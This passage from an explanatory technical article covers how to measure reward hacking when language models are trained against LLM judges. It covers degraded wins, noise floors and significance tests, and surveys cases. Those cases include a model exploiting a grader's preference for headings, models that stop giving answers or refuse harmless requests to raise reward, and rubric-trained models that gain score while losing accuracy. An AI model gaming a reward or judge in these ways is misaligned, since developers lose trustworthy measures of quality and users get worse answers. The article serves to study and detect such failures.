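capture index = 1 − (true gain / proxy gain)

A value of 0 means the whole proxy gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and anything above 1 means quality fell. The example with ΔP = 14 and ΔF = −3 would score 1.21. Wang, Du and colleagues calculate the index only when the proxy gain is at least 0.25 standard deviations, because dividing by a tiny gain gives erratic results. At the end of reinforcement learning, the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four pairings of model and reward model. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, as the proxy reward kept climbing after the true reward had levelled off.

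Measuring the unconfirmed gain as a share of each rise can change the ranking again. OS-Themis had a smaller unconfirmed gain than SeekJudge in points, but a larger one as a share of its rise (37% versus 31%).

Standard deviations provide a common unit, but an artificial one, because its size depends on the reference answers. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 3 points. If 70% of the reference answers are right, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong mark is 46 points, and the fall is 0.07 standard deviations. If 95% are right, the standard deviation is 22 points, and the same fall is 0.14 standard deviations, so it counts twice as much against the judge's gain.

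Sometimes only the directions of the two changes are safe to interpret. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy's rating from its own training judge rose by 164, from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a common reference judge fell by 301, from 803 to 502. The two sets of ratings come from separate fits, so adding the rise to the fall gives a meaningless number, but it is still informative that the ratings moved in opposite directions.

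Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, take this position even though both their judges use percentages. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers separately. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Yang, Guo and colleagues write that they "never interpret the size of the gap", because a fixed bias in either judge would change it. Such a bias couldn't make one score fall as the other rises. They still count a narrower gap among the benefits of their training method. Looking only for scores that move in opposite directions would miss a case like Zhou's, in which accuracy stayed flat.

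### Reporting the difference with its parts

An evaluator should therefore report ΔP and ΔF separately beside any difference between them, as Wahi recommends for proxy and true reward. For the example at the start, a complete report would state that the judge preferred the trained model on 64% of 1,000 questions, counting ties as half a win, that accuracy fell from 70% to 67%, and that the unconfirmed gain was 17 points, using win rate above 50% as the scale. Readers who prefer wins minus losses can then calculate that the gain would be 31 points on that scale.

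Medical researchers use a similar practice for trials that combine several outcomes, such as death and hospital admission, into one comparison between patients. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* recommends reporting the win difference beside the ratio of wins to losses and breaking it down by outcome. In the COAPT heart-failure trial, 9.0 points of the 17.0-point win difference came from deaths and 8.0 from hospital admissions. The case for separate figures is stronger with language models, because a judge's preference and a factual check don't come from the same set of comparisons, as the outcomes in such a trial do.

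The difference also needs its own margin of error. The simplest method is to score the judge's verdict on each question from 0 to 1, then subtract 0.5 and the change in correctness (−1, 0 or +1). The spread of the resulting values gives the standard error, as it does for a win rate with ties. In the example, the win rate has a standard error of 1.5 points. If 13% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the factual change has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the two were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 21. The interval would be narrower if the judge tended to prefer whichever answer was right.

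The report should also name the factual grader. Amatya and colleagues found that FactGRPO's accuracy on SimpleQA was 1.8 points above the base model's with GPT-4o as the grader and 2.3 points above with gpt-oss-120b. Either figure can be used, as long as the same grader scores both models.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends also stating the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. It advises against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Averaging the unconfirmed gain over maths problems, biographies and computer tasks would pool them, and a large positive value in one could cancel a negative value in another, leaving an average close to zero.

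## Counting the wins in which accuracy fell

The unconfirmed gain is the difference between two totals, so it doesn't show whether the winning answers are the ones that became less accurate. A model with a 64% win rate and a 3-point fall in accuracy could have won or lost most of the comparisons in which it made new errors. To find out which, we need to compare the judge's verdict with the factual check for each prompt.

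A *degraded win* is a prompt on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer although it is less accurate than the base model's, as in the telegraph example. The *degraded-win rate* is the share of all prompts that are degraded wins. The name is descriptive and isn't an established term. The *negative flip rate* is an established, closely related measure that doesn't involve a judge. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines it as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong.

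### What pairing adds to averages

Accuracy can stay level while many answers change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with compressed versions of itself on 25,282 benchmark questions. One version got 1,095 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 1,106 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.04 percentage points, although nearly 9% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. Training against a judge could produce the same pattern. If the judge preferred most of the newly wrong answers, a net accuracy change of zero would not show it.

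In an invented example, a base model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the trained model gets 570. The judge prefers the trained model's answer on 640 of the 1,000 questions.

| Trained model's answer | Wins | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected (wrong before, right now) | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Unchanged (right or wrong both times) | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| Newly wrong (right before, wrong now) | 190 | 80 | 270 |
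| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The degraded-win rate is 190 out of 1,000 comparisons, or 19.0%. The share of wins that were degraded is 190 out of 640, or 29.7%, and an evaluator should report it separately. A model that won only 100 of the 1,000 comparisons, 50 of them with newly wrong answers, would have a degraded-win rate of 5%, even though half its wins were degraded.

Among the losses, 22.2% of the answers are newly wrong. The share is 7.5 points higher among the wins, with a standard error of 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the judge detected errors and penalized them, the share would be lower among the wins. This doesn't show that the judge prefers errors, because the trained model may write its longest answers on obscure topics, where the judge may favor their length and the model may also make the most mistakes.

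### Testing whether accuracy fell

Factual accuracy fell by 3 points in the example. If each question is scored −1, 0 or +1 for its change in correctness, the variance is the share of answers that switched minus the square of the average change, or 0.51 − 0.0009. Dividing by the 1,000 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of about −7.4 to +1.4. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not established, even though 270 answers went from right to wrong. In the earlier example, a fall of the same size had a standard error of 1.1 points because only 13% of answers switched.

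Quinn McNemar's 1947 test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each switch is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In the example, 270 of 510 switches went from right to wrong. Equally accurate models would produce at least that many about 10% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues recommend this one-sided test, and their results show why the number of switches alone isn't enough. Another compressed version had 9.0% switches, almost the same share as the first, but 1,241 were losses and 1,042 were gains. That imbalance gives a p-value of about 0.00002, although accuracy fell by only 0.79 points.

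The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If a test asks several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage can get several answers wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and using standard errors that treat each group of related questions as a cluster.

### The noise floor

Some of the wins in a 19% degraded-win rate would occur without any training, because a language model's answers are partly random. Suppose the base model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. If an evaluator samples two answers to every question from this model, the first will be right and the second wrong on 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of the questions. A judge with no preference between them will pick the second answer half the time, which gives a degraded-win rate of 12%.

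The rate of wins in which accuracy fell is the share of prompts that the base model got right and the trained model got wrong, multiplied by how often the judge prefers the trained model on those prompts. The table applies this formula to four cases. In the middle two, the judge prefers the trained model 64% of the time whether or not its answer is right, and each answer is an independent draw.

| Case | Newly wrong | Judge prefers those answers | Degraded wins |
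|---|---|---|---|
| Second sample from the base model | 24.0% | 50% | 12.0% |
| New style, accuracy still 60% | 24.0% | 64% | 15.4% |
| New style, accuracy down to 57% | 25.8% | 64% | 16.5% |
| The worked example | 27.0% | 70% | 19.0% |

On these assumptions, a general preference for the new style and a 3-point fall in accuracy account for 16.5 of the 19 points. Only the remaining 2.5 points could come from errors and wins tending to occur on the same prompts, or from more switching than independent draws would produce.

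The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every question is equally hard. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the chance of a right answer varies widely between questions, and that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p fits it well, where p is the model's average accuracy. If a model gets a question right with probability u, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is u(1 − u). Averaged over this distribution, that chance is p(1 − p)/2, half the figure for equally hard questions. Resampling the base model would then by itself produce 12% newly wrong answers and 6% degraded wins.

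If resampling the base model makes 24% of the answers newly wrong, the trained model's 27% is unremarkable. If resampling makes only 12% newly wrong, training has changed many answers, even though most of the changes cancel out in the average.

The evaluator therefore needs to measure the floor by comparing the base model with itself, using a second answer to every prompt with the same sampling settings, judge and factual check. Lowering the temperature reduces the floor but may not remove it. When Kübler and colleagues reran their uncompressed model with identical settings at temperature zero, 1.3% of the marks still switched overall, and 6.6% switched on a set of hard maths problems. They attribute this to rounding errors. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, about 20% of the marks switched at a temperature of 0.3.

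Floors also depend on which questions are used. In ten runs on MMLU-Pro, 5,604 of 12,032 questions never switched. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping such questions to save money, since they add almost nothing when testing for a fall in accuracy. But dropping them raised the share of switches from 20.6% to 31.1% for one compressed model, and would probably raise a degraded-win rate in the same way. Rates from different sets of questions should therefore be compared only alongside their floors.

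### Testing the rate against its floor

With two base answers per prompt, the evaluator can run a paired test on the degraded wins. For each prompt, the evaluator records whether the trained model's answer is a degraded win over the first base answer, and whether the second base answer is. Suppose the trained model has 190 degraded wins and the second base sample has 120, with 25 prompts in both groups. Then only the trained model has a degraded win on 165 prompts, and only the second base sample has one on 95. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two outcomes were equally probable.

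A significant result still wouldn't prove that accuracy fell. The second row of the table has 15.4% degraded wins, well above the 12% floor, with no change in accuracy. The judge prefers the new style, so more of the ordinary random errors occur in winning answers. An evaluator should therefore report both the test for degraded wins and the test for the change in factual accuracy.

Averaging the degraded-win rate over many pairs of answers makes it more precise but leaves the floor at 12%, because each pair still consists of two random draws. Taking ten answers per question from each model and counting the questions with fewer right answers doesn't remove the floor either. If the base model has a 60% chance of being right on each question, a second set of ten answers from it will contain fewer right ones than the first on about 41% of questions. Counting only drops of at least four right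 answers lowers this to about 5%, but misses smaller real declines.

Extra answers to each question are more useful for testing the factual change. Sida Wang found that noise from sampling answers is typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 8 points to reach significance, compared with 2 to 4 points after averaging several answers per problem.

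The single-answer rate is still worth reporting alongside its floor, because it counts individual answers that users could have received.

### Thresholds for graded scores

Right-or-wrong questions need no threshold for counting a fall in accuracy, but long answers usually have a graded factual score, such as the precision of their claims. If any decrease counts, almost every prompt is classed as either better or worse. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of what breaks when developers update a model, reports negative flip rates for various updates and tasks, the highest above 60%. Negative flips were especially common on a summarisation task with a continuous score.

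Short answers cross a fixed percentage-point threshold with fewer errors than long ones do. One extra false claim lowers precision by 5 points in an answer with 20 claims but by 20 points in an answer with five, so only the shorter answer would cross a 10-point threshold. When answers vary in length, a threshold of one or two extra false claims may be easier to interpret, although longer answers have more chances to cross it.

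Comparing the base model with itself can also help set the threshold. For example, an evaluator could choose the smallest drop in accuracy that no more than 5% of resampled base answers exceed. It is best to fix the threshold before looking at the trained model, and to also report the rate at one or two other thresholds.

Scores given by a language model need particularly wide thresholds. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a single score on a 10-point scale has a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points. The difference between two such scores would have a margin of about 1.7 points if their errors are independent, so a one-point drop on one prompt is weak evidence that accuracy fell.

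A test for an overall fall in accuracy works better without the thresholds used to count degraded wins. Kübler and colleagues found that turning graded scores into right-or-wrong marks loses information, and they recommend a permutation test instead. The test swaps the two models' scores on a random selection of prompts, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

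### Ties, refusals and wrong labels

An evaluator who counts ties as half a win should treat degraded wins the same way. Suppose that, of the 270 newly wrong answers, the judge prefers 150 in both orders, rejects 40 in both orders, and prefers the other 80 in only one order. Counting each split verdict as half a win gives a total of 190, as in the table. Counting only outright wins gives 150, or 15.0% of prompts. Either rule works if the base-against-itself comparison uses it too.

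Refusals are harder to classify. If accuracy means the share of all questions answered correctly, a trained model becomes less accurate when it replies "I don't know" to a question the base model got right. It makes sense to list such cases separately from newly wrong answers.

Errors in the factual check distort this count more than they distort the factual change, where many of them cancel. The formula that relates true to measured precision holds for any yes-or-no label, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to accuracy and to win rates. Suppose 2% of answers are newly wrong, and the check labels 95% of these and 5% of all other answers as newly wrong. The measured share is then 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of the answers labelled newly wrong are not. People should therefore read a sample of the apparent degraded wins, especially when the rate is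 low.

Noise in the judge's verdicts may make a real link between winning and becoming wrong look weaker than it is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that an average of 14% of pairwise verdicts changed when the judge ran again. Random reversals move newly wrong answers between wins and losses, which brings their shares in the two groups closer together. Repeating each judgement and taking the majority reduces this problem.

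### Failures among the answers a reward prefers

Two studies from 2026 count reward hacking item by item, in ways that resemble the degraded-win rate. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The first reward depended only on the risk label and whether the model refused, and for ambiguous images it was higher for refusing than for answering. A second reward also gave credit for words that appeared in a reference answer.

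A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the measure of quality. It labelled each trained model's answer as hacking or not, for instance when the model refused a harmless request. In a separate comparison, it scored the base model's and the trained model's answers from 0 to 10. The results on 320 clear-cut prompts were:

| Model size | Hacking, first reward | Hacking, second reward | Scored below base, second reward | Average score change, second reward |
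|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Larger models and the better reward reduced hacking. Adding a keyword check for objects in the image made hacking slightly more common at every model size, probably because a model could satisfy the check by naming objects. Ambiguous prompts also increased it. In a stress test that gave the highest reward for one exact refusal phrase, hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO, the training algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and 67–68% with RLOO, a related algorithm.

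Yao and colleagues also calculate a "newly rewarded failure rate", the share of answers labeled as hacking among those that the training reward scores above the base model's. In several settings this rate was higher than the share among all answers, and they conclude that training was actively creating failures. The worked example makes a similar comparison, between 29.7% of wins and 27.0% of all prompts. Unlike a fall in accuracy, however, the hacking label describes only the trained model's answer, so the failure may not be new.

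For example, suppose the base model wrongly refuses a harmless request with "I'm sorry, I cannot", and the trained model refuses it with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that". The rewards include a bonus of 0.1 for answers longer than five words and a penalty of 0.01 per word, so the second refusal scores 0.07 higher. It would count as a newly rewarded failure even though both models failed. A higher failure rate among rewarded answers does show that reward gains and failures are correlated, but showing that training created the failures would also require labeling the base model's answers.

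The share of answers scored below the base model's does compare the two models, but there is no estimate of how large it would be from sampling noise alone. If a second sample from the base model replaced the trained model's answer, it would score lower than the first about as often as higher, and with few ties both shares would be close to 50%. The 26–42% in the table could therefore occur without any harm from training. With the first reward, the 32B model's answers scored lower 54.9% of the time, which is more than resampling should produce. But the excess over 50% is within the margin of error, which is about 5.5 points for 320 prompts. The judge's instructions also always placed the base model's answer first and identified it as the baseline, which could have biased the scores.

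Counting the prompts on which the reward rose but the pairwise score fell would come closest to a degraded-win rate. This count would still rely on another model's rating of appropriate behaviour rather than measure factual accuracy.

### Opposite movements between checkpoints

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) follows 64 prompts through the training of models about the size of GPT-2. For each prompt, it compares the answers at two neighbouring checkpoints. It counts the change between them as reward hacking if the learned reward rises while the score from an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default, falls. It uses a second outside judge, GPT-4o-mini by default, to check whether the judges agree.

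Under the most aggressive training, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%, 95% interval 10.2% to 18.8%) met this definition. Penalising answers on which the reward model was uncertain lowered the rate to about 11%, although the intervals for the reduction include zero.

Abahana also reports the other combinations, which makes it possible to estimate what chance would produce. Both scores moved in 120 of the 256 transitions:

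| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Learned reward fell | 30 | 27 |

The reward rose in 63 of these transitions and the judge's score fell in 64. If the two were unrelated, about 34 of all 256 transitions (13.1%) would combine a rising reward with a falling judge's score. The observed 37 is not significantly higher, so the count doesn't show that optimisation made them diverge. A reward unrelated to the judge's score would still be a problem for training, since the reward is supposed to track quality.

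Of the 64 prompts, 38 had repeated reward-hacking transitions, which Abahana interprets as failures concentrating on particular prompts. But there were 127 reward-hacking transitions in total across all the training runs, and scattering that many at random over 64 prompts would also give about 38 prompts with two or more.

The study's early-warning model may also be responding to noise. Given a hacking transition and a non-hacking one, it ranked the hacking one as riskier 82% of the time, using only information from before the change. Its strongest predictor was a high previous score from the judge, and a low previous learned reward also raised the predicted risk. Unusually high scores tend to fall the next time and unusually low ones tend to rise, even if nothing has changed.

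The count also depends on the threshold. The default counts any change larger than a tiny rounding tolerance, which gives 127 transitions. Requiring the scores to change by at least 0.2 reduces this to 86. Even a change of 0.2 is far below the margin of error for a single judge's score, and the study took only one score per answer from each judge.

A rate per transition also doesn't show how the finished model compares with its base. An answer that gets worse between steps 200 and 400 but recovers by step 600 would count as a failure, although the final answer is as good as the first. The rate can also miss reward hacking. If the judge's score fell in one transition while the reward stayed flat, and the reward rose in the next while the score stayed low, neither transition would count, but the final answer would have a higher reward and a lower score than the base model's.

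## Finding out why judge and facts disagree in a training run

A gap between the judge's gain and the change in factual accuracy can have several causes. In the example with a 64% win rate and a 3-point fall in accuracy, the trained model may have learned to write persuasive falsehoods, in which case the developer would need to change the reward. The model may also have hit a length limit before reaching its answer, in which case the developer would need to change the limit. Or the program that reads the answers may have missed some of them and need fixing.

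Each likely cause has a check that can help to identify it:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Some answers have no score | Count missing scores for each model, then recalculate with all of them wrong and all of them right |
| The trained model stopped giving answers | Count right, wrong and absent answers separately, and rerun both models with a higher length limit |
| The grader responds to format | Search the answers for the reference, and regrade the base model's answers in the new format |
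| The judge misapplied its criteria | Have stronger judges apply the same criteria |
| The criteria left out accuracy | Have the same judges compare the answers without the criteria |
| Correct answers were out of reach | Check whether the model and the judge had the information they needed |
| The model learned to make false claims that win | Compare its claims with the source, separately for wins and losses |

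Judge and facts can disagree for several reasons in the same run. Measurement faults are worth ruling out first because they are easy to check and can look like the other causes.

### Missing scores

A factual check sometimes returns no score, for example because a program can't find the answer in the model's output. Many evaluation programs then leave that question out of the average. This does little harm if the same questions are missing for the base and trained models, but training can change how a model writes and therefore which of its answers get a score.

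*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, found that the official evaluator for ConditionalQA, a question-answering test, left missing predictions out of its average. Three models attempted the same 285 questions. Haiku had no missing predictions, Luna had 24 and Gemma had 53. Counting missing predictions as zero lowered Luna's and Gemma's scores but not Haiku's. A model that averaged 60% on 232 questions and had no prediction for the other 53 would average 49% over all 285. The audit compared three separate models, but a trained model that broke the expected format more often than its base would get an inflated score in the same way.

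A missing score shouldn't always count as zero. The audit, for example, still accepted an empty list of answers as a valid reply to an unanswerable question. A score can also be missing because the grader failed to produce one. When Amatya and colleagues regraded TruthfulQA with gpt-oss-120b, it left up to 58 of a model's 817 answers ungraded, and the published rates exclude them. If a model had 58 ungraded answers and got 45% of the others right, its accuracy over all 817 could be anywhere from 42% to 49%. That range could easily hide a 3-point difference between two models. Having a person grade the 58 answers would remove this uncertainty.

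Even when no scores are missing, the average can change because the model has changed the mix of things the check scores. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines models that answer questions from retrieved passages and earn reward for sentences the passages support. In samples from the base models, sentences in the model's own words lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, so a model can earn more reward by copying more. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on this reward with GRPO, copied more and more until it nearly stopped writing its own sentences. Each defence the researchers tried replaced this shortcut with another.

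Suppose 5% of copied sentences and 20% of the model's own sentences lack support. If the model goes from copying two sentences in ten to copying eight in ten, the supported share rises from 83% to 92%, even though its own sentences are no more reliable. The factual change would then look too favourable and the unconfirmed gain too small. Scoring the two kinds of sentence separately avoids this.

### Answers that never arrive

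In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for sounding like a lawyer. The reward came from a formula rather than a judge, and the formula counted citations, legal terms and words regardless of whether the answer was correct. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per response, legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and average length from 107 to 193 words. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

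On its own, that fall looks like a massive loss of legal knowledge. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| Trained model | 23 | 12 | 285 |

The trained model gave far fewer wrong answers than its base, but it had mostly stopped writing the required line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the base model, but its figure is based on 35 answers and has a 95% interval of 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one right answer out of five. These results don't establish whether the model kept its legal ability. The base model had shown little to begin with, since guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

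The choice of score also matters. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By the counts above, its average fell from 0.10 to 0.03. This score barely reflects the change because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero.

The answer lines may be missing because many responses hit the 256-token limit before they reached the answer, which the instructions put at the end. The reward favored longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens, and average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer.

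Sahoo and Shenk don't fully favour either explanation, but they prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under their reward. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, legal terms and length with or without an answer line. Under that assumption, a long essay earns the same reward whether or not it ends in an answer. The proof therefore shows that answering doesn't raise the reward, but not that it lowers it. The length limit does give the model a reason not to answer, because an answer line uses tokens that could otherwise earn reward.

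Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would help to separate the two explanations and requires no further training. If most responses then ended in an answer, the limit was the cause. Sahoo and Shenk leave this test to future work. They also trained only one model, so the size of the effect could differ in another run.

*A-RSI* (2026), which presents a training method for models that handle both images and text, reran its evaluation with the output limit doubled to 8,192 tokens for both the base model and the trained one. The trained model was still 3.25 points ahead over eleven benchmarks, so its advantage didn't depend on fitting its answers into the original limit.

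Answer lines can disappear for other reasons. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a model trained on scores for its individual reasoning steps stopped putting its final answer in the box where the checker looked for it. It wrote about one box per 200 responses, and measured accuracy was 4.3%. Adding a reward for correct final answers didn't raise accuracy, which was then 4.0%. Counting the boxes would quickly reveal this fault, but someone would have to read a sample of the unboxed solutions to find out whether the model could still solve the problems.

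Some models decline to answer because training rewards them for it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) traces what happened to each of the base model's answers when training allowed the model to say "I don't know". The table gives two figures for each outcome, the first for training with Claude Sonnet as the judge and the second for training with a judge that saw the reference answer:

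| Base model's answer | Right after training | Declined after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confident | 6% / 6% | 24% / 44% | 70% / 50% |
| Wrong, unsure | 8% / 8% | 49% / 70% | 42% / 22% |
| Right, confident | 93% / 86% | 6% / 13% | 1% / 1% |
| Right, unsure | 68% / 63% | 20% / 30% | 12% / 7% |

Training seldom corrected an error with either judge. Its main effect was to turn wrong answers into refusals, and it did this least for the errors that the base model had made confidently. The judge with the reference removed more errors but also led the model to withhold more right answers. (The two sets of runs cover somewhat different models and questions, so the comparison between judges is approximate.)

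The legal study also shows that a check can fail because it resembles the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that look expert without being correct, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum. Their citation check had a different problem. It only required each party's name to contain at least three characters, so it accepted all 12 case names it found in one set of the trained model's responses, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Looking up the names in a database of court cases would have tested whether the cases were real.

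### A grader that responds to format

A judge can also accept answers that are plainly wrong. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found an example by accident while comparing 16 training runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct. After about 400 steps, GPT-4o's scores for the model rose sharply, both on HotpotQA and on SimpleQA, which wasn't used in training. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

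Su gives two figures for SimpleQA after the jump. The curve recorded during training reaches about 95%, while a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training gives 31.3%. Both are the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct, so neither measures how many were right. Su doesn't explain the difference, which is far too large to be sampling error from using 150 questions. The lower figure is better to use because all the follow-up tests start from it.

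The first of these tests searched each answer for the reference or its significant words. GPT-4o accepted 5.3% of the base model's answers, and the search found the reference in 8.0%. For the trained model, the figures were 31.3% and 6.7%. The judge gain was 26 points, the factual change about −1 and the unconfirmed gain about 27. Of the 47 answers that GPT-4o accepted from the trained model, 40 didn't contain the reference. A text search can miss a right answer in different words or count a wrong answer that mentions the reference in passing. But headings and bold text don't affect it, and its errors could hardly produce a gap this large.

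This happened even though GPT-4o could see the right answer, unlike the judges in Zhou's experiments.

Su then checked whether the marks were just erratic by having GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. It accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time, and at least 95% of the answers got the same mark in all five rounds. This rules out random error, but not a consistent bias.

The trained model's answers had a distinctive look. On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings and 55% had a section labelled "Key context", compared with at most 22% and 13% in any other run. To test whether this look was responsible, Su had GPT-4o, and then GPT-5, add structure to each model's answers without changing what they said. GPT-4o then graded the new versions:

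| Answers | As written | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Base model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained model, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Trained model, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting more than tripled the base model's marks on SimpleQA. Su concludes that format explains the trained model's success, and that reformatting the trained model's answers barely helps because training has already given them a style that suits the judge. Three of the four results for the trained model fit this explanation, but the fourth, a 10-point rise on SimpleQA, does not.

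The test also doesn't rule out that GPT-4o and GPT-5, which know many more facts than a model with 4 billion parameters, may have corrected some answers while tidying them. Searching the reformatted answers for the reference would have shown this, but Su reports no such search. The trained model's own answers are better evidence, because its marks rose sharply while the number of matches hardly changed.

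Su replaced the grader's long instructions, which contained many examples and special cases, with a five-line instruction to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem hasn't returned in "many more" runs, which is encouraging, but the exploit was rare to begin with. If it had a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in each run, there would be about a 36% chance of not seeing it in 16 further runs. Training the same model on HotpotQA several times with each set of instructions would test the repair more directly.

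### A rubric that leaves things out

Many developers now give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. This can go wrong if the judge marks criteria incorrectly, or if the rubric omits something important, even when the judge marks every criterion correctly.

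Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to grade answers against the rubric criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, checked the results.

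To find marking errors, the researchers kept the rubric and answers the same and changed only the judge. At each checkpoint, they looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

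Some of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may reflect a lack of real progress. Once a model stops learning to meet new criteria, a larger share of its new marks will be mistaken even if the judge is no easier to fool. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, support the more worrying interpretation. The HealthBench score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

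In about a third of the 53,447 errors, the judge gave credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion with several parts. In another third, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. The rest were mostly loose matches, such as accepting a related concept or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

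To find faults in the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare answers with and without the rubric. The answers came from the base model and the medical model trained with the better judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the base model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

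The rubrics' weights offer a plausible explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. After training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. With the weights applied, the gain is worth about 13 points of reward and the loss about 0.2, so the reward could rise while the model got slightly worse at avoiding errors.

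A better training judge reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. In a separate comparison across all four runs, the overall quality rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. When responses were compared without a rubric, the base model still won most comparisons in all four runs.

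Language models rated factual correctness, so a fall in that rating isn't equivalent to a fall in accuracy measured against references. Conciseness fell almost three times as much as any other quality, and a judge that penalizes wordy answers may also lower their accuracy ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted claims and found that the trained model made more incorrect ones, but it made more claims overall, so the share that was incorrect may not have changed. They didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline, and they ran each configuration only once.

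They also devised a cheaper warning sign that needs no panel. The model writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In each run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward kept climbing almost to the last checkpoint. A developer can use the measure to decide when to stop a run with a poor judge, but not to find what the rubric omits, because the rubric is its standard.

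### When correct answers are out of reach

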